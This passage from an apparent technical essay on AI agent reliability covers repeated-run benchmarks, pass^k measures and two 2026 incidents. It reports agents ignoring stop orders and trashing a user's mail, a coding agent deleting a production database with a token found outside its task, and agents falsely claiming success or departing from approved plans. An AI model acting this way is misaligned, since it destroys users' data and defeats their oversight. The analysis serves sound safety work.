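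The agents also worked in separate copies of the code, which limited the harm their mistakes could do. About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a folder started to disrupt each other's work with commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes. Sumner banned the commands and later divided the agents among four copies. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, and he says these needed stronger isolation than instructions alone could provide. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. None of this affected Bun's users, who were running the old version.

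Even a million checks missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all of which the team has fixed. One of them cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. In a blog post two days after the merge, Liu (2026) had objected that a test suite confirms known behaviour on known paths but reveals little about error handling, heavy loads or several things happening at once. The regressions partly support this objection, although 19 is a small number for a million-line change.

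The agents finished the port, a year's worth of programming, in 11 days, but the staged release took much longer because the team needed weeks of real use to gain confidence in the result. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began feeding random input to Bun's parsers around the clock. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, the software developer Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 inside his copy of Claude Code. Bun's most recent ordinary release was still 1.3.14, from 12 May, and the Rust version was available to the public only as a preview.

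Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company also moved ten code packages to new languages within a month, using the same kind of loop as with Bun. Translation suits this kind of loop unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

### Why a booking can't be tested the same way

A hotel booking has no old version to compare with. The only specification is the user's sentence and Bob's email, and if they are ambiguous, the user may be the only one who knows the right answer. Anthropic notes more broadly that people can run code to see if it works, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

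The user also can't make a copy of Airbnb to practise on. A realistic rehearsal would need the same listings and dates but no real payment or host, and only Airbnb could provide that. Giving the agent eleven days instead of 45 seconds wouldn't change this.

Chen and colleagues' system predicts which slow command an agent will issue next and runs it early in an isolated copy of the file system. It keeps the result only if the agent then issues that command and the original files haven't changed. Together with a method for predicting the results of commands, this cut average running time by 12% to 33% in replayed runs, depending on the speed of the model. The system runs an action early only if it can isolate the effects, so it could safely do this with a script that renames a thousand files, but not with a payment.

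An agent can still rehearse the parts of an errand that change nothing. In the calendar example, the first three model calls only search and read, so the agent could run them two more times and compare the meeting times before writing any to the calendar. This would take less time than three full rehearsals and need no copy of anything. It would catch a date that the model misread once by chance. But if the model took "Thursday" to mean the wrong week every time, all three readings would agree and the wrong date would go into the calendar.

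## How often does an agent succeed when the same task is repeated?

Repeating a task shows how much an agent's success depends on luck, provided there is a way to check whether each result is correct. Benchmarks have checkers, and researchers can reset the test accounts between runs. In 2026, several groups ran each task between five and twenty times.

People rarely use an agent only once, so small failure rates add up. If an agent gets the weekly calendar errand right 99% of the time, its chance of going a year without a mistake is 0.99⁵², or about 59%.

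### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Reporting pass^k for agents began with τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests such as refunds and booking changes.

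Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, matters to a programmer who can test all five and keep one that works. Someone whose agent makes payments needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a wrong payment goes out before the next attempt starts.

Suppose that an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task. If someone draws k of those runs at random, the chance that all of them are successes is

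pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For an agent that succeeds in 3 of 20 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 60%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because nobody can draw five successes from three.

An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed) of 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth would have a pass^k of 90% for every k. It would also be the easiest of the three to use, because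 users could learn which tasks not to give it.

Passing a task five times out of five is weak evidence that an agent can do it reliably. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a one-in-three chance of passing all five runs, but only about a 1% chance of passing twenty out of twenty.

### Multiplying errors step by step

People often apply the same multiplication to the steps within one run. If a task takes m steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the run succeeds with probability pᵐ. A twenty-step run would succeed 82% of the time if each step had a 99% chance of success, but only 36% of the time if each had a 95% chance. By this reasoning, an agent that seems very good at single actions would fail most long tasks.

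The formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error. An agent in a loop sees the result of each action and may correct its errors. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance that each step ends correctly rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors therefore ends up with 99% of steps right, and its chance of finishing twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%. But it can repair only the errors it notices, so it would not fix a valid booking for the wrong week.

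The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *APIFlow-Bench* using simulated online services. In each simulated world they built a series of up to 20 related jobs and gave them to agents individually and in chains. One job starts with a nightly data request that fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number.

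GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, so the formula predicts it would pass about 35% of the 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. On the nine full-length worlds without a large block of chains that every model failed, 19 models passed 74.4% of chains, compared with a predicted 41.4%.

Part of this difference comes from how the benchmark grades a chain. The grader checks only the last job and the earlier results that later jobs depend on, so an agent can skip some of the work. The median successful run on these chains made 14 tool calls, fewer than one per job. Wan and colleagues also think a model's results within a world are correlated, because a model that handles the early jobs tends to handle the later ones. They didn't measure how much each explanation contributes, so their result is good evidence against naive multiplication but doesn't show how well agents recover.

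Their failed runs were also very unevenly spread. In 169 of the 219 failures on the nine worlds, the agent left the service in the correct state but reported the answer incorrectly, and 167 of those 169 failures came from just two worlds. An agent that makes very few errors elsewhere can therefore fail a chain because of a particular difficulty near its end.

Correlated errors make a single agent more likely to complete a long chain of steps, but they make a second agent less useful as a backup. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If an agent fails one time in ten, a second agent on the same model will miss far more than a tenth of the first agent's errors when both have trouble with the same things.

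### Twenty runs of the same business task

Li, Ko and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks from online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. A customer might want to change a booking, or an employee might want access to a program. The agent has to follow a written policy, ask for missing details and make the right changes in a database. Another model plays the customer. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the correct one. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain requirements.

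Each of 18 models attempted each task 20 times. The table divides the 507 tasks by how many of those runs succeeded:

| Model | Success rate in one run | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
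| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 46.9% for Astra, 47.5% for Opus 5 and 11.8% for GPT-5.2. They say they calculate it as (c/n)²⁰, which still gives a task 36% credit when one of twenty runs fails. The shares of tasks passed on every run are 45.6%, 47.5% and 8.7%, respectively. The published figure for Opus 5 equals the share it passed on every run, which is odd under that formula, so the counts in the table are a safer basis for comparison.

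Astra and Opus 5 behaved very differently from the other models. Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, compared with a third for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had a higher success rate in a single run, but Astra had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed every time and more than three times as many that it never passed.

Nearly four fifths of Astra's successful runs came from tasks that it never failed, so if it succeeds when a user rehearses a task of this kind, it will probably succeed again. For GPT-5.2 the share was under a fifth, so one successful rehearsal is much weaker evidence that the next run will succeed.

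Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed between runs. Li and colleagues used two models to check the customer's replies for claims that the task didn't support. These checks flagged 24% of its replies to GPT-5.2 and 1.7% of its replies to Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, but unsupported claims by the customer may still partly explain GPT-5.2's poor record.

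Failed runs often appeared to have finished normally. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 67% ended cleanly after the agent had tried to change something, with no explicit error in the last tool response. A business that looked only for error messages would therefore have missed most of the failures. The database check found unintended extra changes in 43% of the failed runs.

Even the leading models were weak at recovering from problems. Li and colleagues classified 97% of Astra's failures and 96% of Opus 5's as failures to recover from tool errors, unmet preconditions or fruitless searches. In one example, an employee asks for write access to a program he can already read. The tool for granting access returns an error because he already has some access, and the agent doesn't recover. The percentages probably overstate the problem, because a failure that fits several categories automatically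 goes into this one.

### Five runs on easier and harder work

Wan and colleagues found much steadier performance on APIFlow-Bench, where they ran 467 tasks five times each on 19 models. For the strongest models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the success rate in one run. But GPT-5.4 mini fell by 26.3 points, from 68.5% to 42.2%.

The share of tasks that a model completed at least once in five attempts (pass@5) ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3% across all 19 models, while the share it completed all five times (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Given five attempts, even the weakest model could do almost everything the strongest could, and the main difference was how consistently it succeeded. The strongest models' scores dropped little between the two measures partly because many tasks were easy. Over half of the 467 tasks were single jobs, on which 18 of the 19 models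 succeeded between 88% and 97% of the time.

Harder programming work gives a different picture. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, collected 100 change requests from engineers who know the code in question. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Seven models attempted each one five times, and the grader gave partial credit for incomplete work. The columns below count only runs with full credit:

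| Model | Share of runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once in five | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at more tasks. Opus 5.5 was also slightly more likely to earn full credit in any one attempt, so Vrdoljak and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that a user who needs a single attempt to succeed would value Astra's reliability. Astra's advantage is that a user could more easily learn which tasks to give it.

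Inconsistency looks larger here than it would in ordinary programming because the benchmark's tasks were chosen to be difficult for current models. This tends to exclude tasks that a leading model solves every time. Runs that hit a limit on steps or output were replaced, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, though a user would have experienced many of them as failures.

The results also count against the simple step formula, in which every step carries the same independent risk of ruining the result. If that were right, the longest runs should have scored noticeably worse, but within each model, longer runs scored neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Opus 5.5 took 160, yet their average scores did not differ significantly.

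### Auditing a recorded success

Most leaderboards don't show whether a recorded success would happen again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined existing benchmark scores. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again, whether the agent worked out its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether the score held up over five new runs.

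The repeat runs used 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, and all 66 tasks from a version of Terminal-Bench. A task counted as unstable if its five runs didn't all have the same outcome (pass, partial pass or fail). Terminal-Bench has no partial passes. On Agents' Last Exam, the share of unstable tasks ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

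When tasks were repeated, agents tended to do worse on those with a recorded pass and better on those with a recorded failure, as one would expect if luck had affected the original scores. These changes cancel out in a benchmark's average, so the average can look steady while results on individual tasks change a good deal.

Most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once and 12 of those every time. Its scores on most of the other tasks barely changed between runs. An overall figure such as "25% of tasks are unstable" therefore means that an agent is very steady on most tasks and nearly as likely to fail as to pass on some.

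Five runs may be too few to measure instability well. Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in two separate campaigns with the same settings, and found 25% of tasks unstable in one and 46% in the other. The second campaign used 50 of the 87 tasks from the first. If those 50 were typical, about 13 would have been unstable, but 23 were. Differences of a few percentage points between models on this measure therefore deserve little weight.

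Their other checks cast doubt on every pass^k figure, because repeated success is weak evidence of reliability if the grader is wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, they found no trace of real computation in 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 recorded passes, compared with 1 of Opus 5's 22. They also confirmed that every model falsely claimed success, on between 17 and 55 of 97 tasks. About half of Sonnet 4.6's 55 false claims were milder overstatements with no specific defect behind them. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes satisfied all four checks, though the standard was strict, since a pass also failed if nobody could rerun its grader offline.

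### Reliability as more than repetition

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. The paper, which first appeared in February, divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total. It applies these to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

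The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers also used 26 of 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier check had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, choosing its actions as it went. In separate tests, the researchers reworded the requests, changed the names and formats in the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was.

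| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs are similar from run to run | Little improvement in outcomes; costs vary widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, new formats and rewording | Faults and formats do little harm; rewording still hurts many models |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success | Confidence fits the average better; on GAIA it still separates successes from failures poorly |
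| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the results are | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

The two results on confidence are compatible. If an agent claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence matches its average success rate, but the user still can't tell which results to check.

The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run toran, but in a different order. They also handled broken tools better than reworded requests, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. This sensitivity to wording is a problem for personal agents, because users won't phrase a weekly errand the same way every time.

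The paper's main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. This finding depends on how the paper defines overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself an average of three parts, so whether repeated runs have the same outcome makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The paper reports safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

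An agent can also score well on the outcome measure by failing consistently. The score for a task with a success rate of p is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a new model succeeds in four runs out of five on a task its predecessor always failed, it scores 0.36 for consistency on that task and its predecessor scores 1, although most users would prefer the new model.

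Rabanser and colleagues chose this so that they could measure reliability separately from ability. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The scoring may also contribute, since a small model that fails the same tasks every time would get a good consistency score.

### Whether better models close the gap

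Thinkingbox-Bench gives the best support for the view that reliability simply follows from ability, which would mean that builders could wait for better models. Among OpenAI's models, the number of tasks passed every time rose from 44 for GPT-5.2 to 231 for Astra, and among Anthropic's it rose from 70 for Opus 4.6 to 241 for Opus 5. Astra and Opus 5 are both newer than any model Rabanser's group tested, so that paper's description of an industry-wide plateau may already be out of date for this kind of work.

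The improvement wasn't steady, however. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82 tasks in every run, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4, although its single-run success rate was only 3.5 points lower. A company that upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol might have seen little change in its average success rate while many tasks that had always succeeded began to fail occasionally. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever is affected after any change to the model, prompt or tools, because earlier results may no longer apply.

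A more consistent agent does not always succeed more often. For example, Astra's success rate in a single run was 7 points below GPT-5.4's. Both models had the same medium reasoning setting and the same limit on reply length, which may have suited one better than the other.

Terminal-Bench allows two more comparisons between generations. The last column counts recorded passes that turned out to be unstable over five runs:

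| Model | Recorded passes (of 66 tasks) | Unstable passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 |

Both newer versions passed more tasks without adding many unstable passes. But these runs come from a public leaderboard, where settings can differ between entries. Sediqin and colleagues treat the improvements in stability only as trends because the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5's results varied more than Opus 5's.

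The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time has nearly closed for strong models on short, well-defined jobs. The best models on APIFlow-Bench lose less than four points over five runs, and Aggarwal and colleagues found that Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 desktop tasks. The gap remains wide on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time.

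This pattern suggests that as models improve, they go from always failing a task to succeeding sometimes, and then to succeeding almost always. If so, better models will do today's errands reliably, but people will also give them harder errands that they complete only some of the time. The benchmarks are consistent with this account but don't prove it, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception.

Even the best results on business tasks fall well short of what an unsupervised agent would need. Opus 5 passed all its attempts at fewer than half of the Thinkingbox tasks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful if someone reviews its work but unacceptable if its output takes effect directly.

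### Whether planning on the fly is the cause

These experiments show that agents that plan on the fly are often inconsistent, but they don't establish that planning on the fly is the cause, because no experiment also ran the same model on the same tasks with a workflow prepared in advance. That comparison would need repeated runs of both approaches.

The differences between models suggest that planning on the fly only partly explains how reliable an agent is, and that the choice of model can matter much more. All 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench chose their actions during the run, with the same tools and instructions, but the number of tasks each model passed every time ranged from 0 to 241.

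A prepared workflow would still have some of the same sources of variation. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a workflow that asks a model to extract a date may get a different date on another run. Rabanser and colleagues set this randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it and still saw outcomes vary, which they attributed to tiny differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic. The agents on APIFlow-Bench that reached the correct state but misreported the answer failed even though their plan worked.

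Other findings do point towards planning. The agents in Rabanser's experiments changed the order of their actions from run to run, which a fixed procedure would prevent. The reordering may be harmless, since an agent can, for example, check the calendar before or after opening the emails. The paper doesn't show that it caused failures.

Kimi K3 passed 476 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks at least once, but only 68 every time. On the other 408, it found a sequence of actions that worked on one attempt and failed to find one on another. Saving a successful sequence and replaying it might give the right result every time in the benchmark, because each run starts with the same database and the same opening request. A real business would face a different customer with a different order.

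## Which failures would testing the plan have caught?

Whether a trial run would have prevented a particular failure depends on what went wrong, so a user can't judge it from success rates over hundreds of benchmark tasks. Some mistakes would show up the first time anybody ran the plan on a copy of the data. Others arise only at the scale of the user's real data, or do serious harm only because the agent had access it didn't need.

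### Five ways a plan goes wrong

The table sorts plan failures by mechanism. The disk, the lost instruction and the key come from two incidents of 2026 described below.

| What goes wrong | Example | Ordinary stage most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong object | It books the hotel that a different Bob recommended | Adversarial testing, with two Bobs in a test inbox |
| It never checks a precondition | It deletes a storage disk without looking up which systems use it | Rehearsal on an isolated copy |
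| An instruction drops out of a long context | "Don't act until I tell you" disappears when the harness shortens the history | Rehearsal on data as large as the real data |
| The user's wish is unclear | "Clear out my inbox" could mean archive or delete | Requirements |
| Permission is far wider than the task | A key made for managing web addresses can also delete databases | Access limits |

A tester who builds an inbox with two Bobs knows which one is right because he wrote both emails. A user who does a trial run of his own errand doesn't have that advantage, so it's much easier to catch an agent choosing the wrong object before release than during a request. When it's unclear what the user wants, the user has the missing information, and the agent can get it only by asking.

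Wide permissions determine how much a bad plan can destroy, but they aren't really a mistake in the plan. Geambasu and colleagues mention an agent that deleted an entire inbox when its user asked it to remove one confidential message. The request was clear, but the agent was able to do far more than the request required.

### An inbox that was too big

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on a Mac mini and messaging it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

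Willison (2026) describes the screenshot Yue posted of what followed. The agent ran searches and then commands to throw mail away. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

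Accounts of the damage differ. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry audience that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The agent itself later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails, in a message quoted in Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Mail services usually keep archived mail, and hold trashed mail for a while, so Yue could probably get much of it back. It is unclear whether she did.

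Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (the shortening of a full context), and that her instruction was lost in the process. This fits the events, but she hasn't shown that it happened. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) adds that the agent may have reverted to its behavior in an earlier trial on a small inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that someone replying to her post suggested another cause, that standing instructions to "be proactive" had overridden her request. Yue answered that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something. If she did, the agent had conflicting instructions.

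When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question would have put the instruction back into the agent's context.

Yue had used the agent for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox," and she said its success there had made her overconfident. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

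### A database gone in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder gave his side of the story the day after the incident: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account it went like this, on Friday 24 April 2026:

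1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up in which developers try out changes.
2. It ran into credentials that didn't match.
3. Without asking, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
4. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway orders, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
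5. It sent a single request to delete the volume. Railway carried it out at once, without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database and the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane says that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession, but a model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The omissions are easier to confirm, because reading the documentation or looking up the volume would have left a tool call in the log. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands unless the user asks for them, but the quoted rule concerns git, a program for managing versions of code, so it didn't strictly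 cover deleting a volume.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), reports that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site, and the deletion had only made backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane's early statement that the backups were gone was wrong about Railway's off-site copies, but for more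 than a day neither he nor, apparently, the staff he spoke to knew that those copies would work.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. The token in this case covered the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. Those limits control where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that could manage web addresses without also being able to delete disks. The finer permissions he mentions are for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

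TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Abdelwahab partly agrees. Railway's control panel delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions through the API were immediate and final. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

### What would have stopped them

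| Stage | Yue's inbox | PocketOS's database |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Would have shown that the job only needed to read mail | Would have shown that a staging job needs no access to production |
| Rehearsal on a copy | Only if the copy was as large as the real inbox | Only if the same credential problem came up, with no real token in reach |
| Adversarial testing | Could have shown that ordinary stop messages didn't work | Could have shown that the API skipped the 48-hour delay |
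| Access limits | Read-only access would have blocked the first deletion | A token limited to staging would have blocked the request |
| Backups and undo | Trash and archive probably kept the messages for a time | Off-site copies brought the data back |

Access limits would have worked in both cases, even if no one had foreseen how the agent would go wrong. If the harness had given the agent read-only access to that inbox until Yue approved the suggestions, its first command to trash a message would have failed, whatever was left in its context.

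More time to plan might have helped a little in the PocketOS case. A more careful agent could have looked up the volume, seen that production used it, and stopped. In Yue's case, extra time could have made things worse, because an agent that reads more emails before acting fills its context sooner.

A rehearsal would have been of limited help to PocketOS, because the agent was already working in a test environment. The accident happened because the agent had access to a key to the real system. A safe rehearsal needs a copy of the system with no working keys to anything outside it. The copy must also reproduce the mismatched credentials, because the agent had no plan to delete anything until it encountered them.

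Written rules didn't protect either of them. OpenClaw apparently lost Yue's instruction, and after the incident saved it to a memory file that survives compaction. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume, yet could still quote its rules when Crane questioned it afterward. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long technical review, Jarmak (2026) argues that the possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove those abilities. Jarmak also advises operators to keep whatever they need for recovery where the failure can't reach it. Railway's off-site copies met this condition, unlike the backups on the deleted volume.

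Railway apparently had tests for this kind of accident. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive first replied that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and said, "We have evals for this." Railway's own agent, for instance, has automated tests and holds destructive changes for the user's review. But the Cursor agent called an older API directly, where those protections didn't apply, and adversarial testers look for this kind of gap.

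A tester who tried to interrupt a running agent in their own words would have quickly found that OpenClaw stopped only for certain phrases. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that the plain message "stop" would have worked. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had typed both, though her case doesn't appear in the release notes. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "stop, those are the wrong ones" presumably wouldn't work.

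Access limits can be inconvenient. Yue meant to approve some deletions eventually, so she would have had to give the agent more access and then take it away again. Access limits also do little to prevent errors like the wrong Bob, because an agent that is supposed to book a hotel needs permission to book one. These two incidents don't show how common each kind of failure is. They became famous because the damage was large and the owners noticed it the same day, while smaller mistakes, such as archiving one important email, don't make the news.

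### When the agent departs from an approved plan

After the deletions, OpenClaw promised Yue that in future it would "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." Approval helps only if the agent then carries out the plan it showed.

Often it doesn't, at least with smaller models. Oota and colleagues gave their three openly available models the same tasks in three set-ups, with the same tools and step limits. In the first, the model chose each action as it went. In the second, it wrote a plan first, which stayed in context during the same step-by-step loop. In the third, it chose one of four kinds of planning, and a program built for that kind controlled the run. They ran everything three times with different random seeds.

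A user who approves a plan in a chat window is relying on something like the second set-up, in which nothing but the text holds the agent to the plan. The table shows how many of those runs kept to the declared plan:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (tasks on test websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
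| ALFWorld (household text game) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of these benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software bugs. Even on WebArena, the easiest case, DeepSeek followed 85% of its shortest plans but about 25% of those with more than ten steps. The 25% figure varied widely between seeds.

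For somebody approving a plan, these figures may overstate how faithfully agents follow it, because the checking program ignores extra actions. If an agent declared "search the inbox, read the old messages, list suggestions", did all three, and also deleted 300 emails, the run would count as faithful. But the program may also miss a step that the agent carried out in an unexpected way, because it matches steps to actions by fixed rules for each benchmark.

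The controlling programs raised success rates, but most of them wouldn't hold an agent to the plan a user had approved. Only the "predefined" kind writes a complete plan and follows it without changes. The "sequential" kind revises the remaining steps after each result. The "hierarchical" kind hands each sub-goal to a separate worker, which chooses its own actions, and the "search" kind tries out several plans. Oota and colleagues assume the design guarantees that these runs keep to the declared order, and they didn't measure whether the runs did.

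The models were also poor at choosing how to plan. Oota and colleagues ran every kind of planning on every task. On every benchmark, every model had a lower success rate when it chose the kind of planning itself than when it always used the kind that worked best on that benchmark. Worked examples in the prompt raised success by between 0.4 and 16 percentage points. So a user may approve a plan that looks sensible but is the wrong kind for the task, and the agent may then not follow it.

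A bug in the harness can also stop an approval step from working. Cursor has a "Plan Mode" that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted there was a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Crane was in dispute with Cursor when he wrote this. If his account is correct, the failure had little to do with the quality of the plan, and ordinary tests of the harness could have caught it.

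### Testing an agent's planning before release

Developers can't test every future plan, but they can test how well an agent plans in general. In *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents Through Synthesized User Inputs*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024) made what they describe as the first systematic attempt to do this. Nobody knows the right answer to a new request in advance, so their tool, PDoctor, writes the requests itself in a way that lets it check the answers.

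PDoctor begins with a set of rules about the order of several tasks, written in a small formal language. Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, makes sure that at least one order satisfies the rules. PDoctor then turns the rules into a paragraph in ordinary English and gives it to the agent, along with one mock tool for each task. The mock tools do no real work, so mistakes are harmless. Afterwards, PDoctor compares the order of the agent's tool calls with the rules, and the plan is wrong if it breaks any of them.

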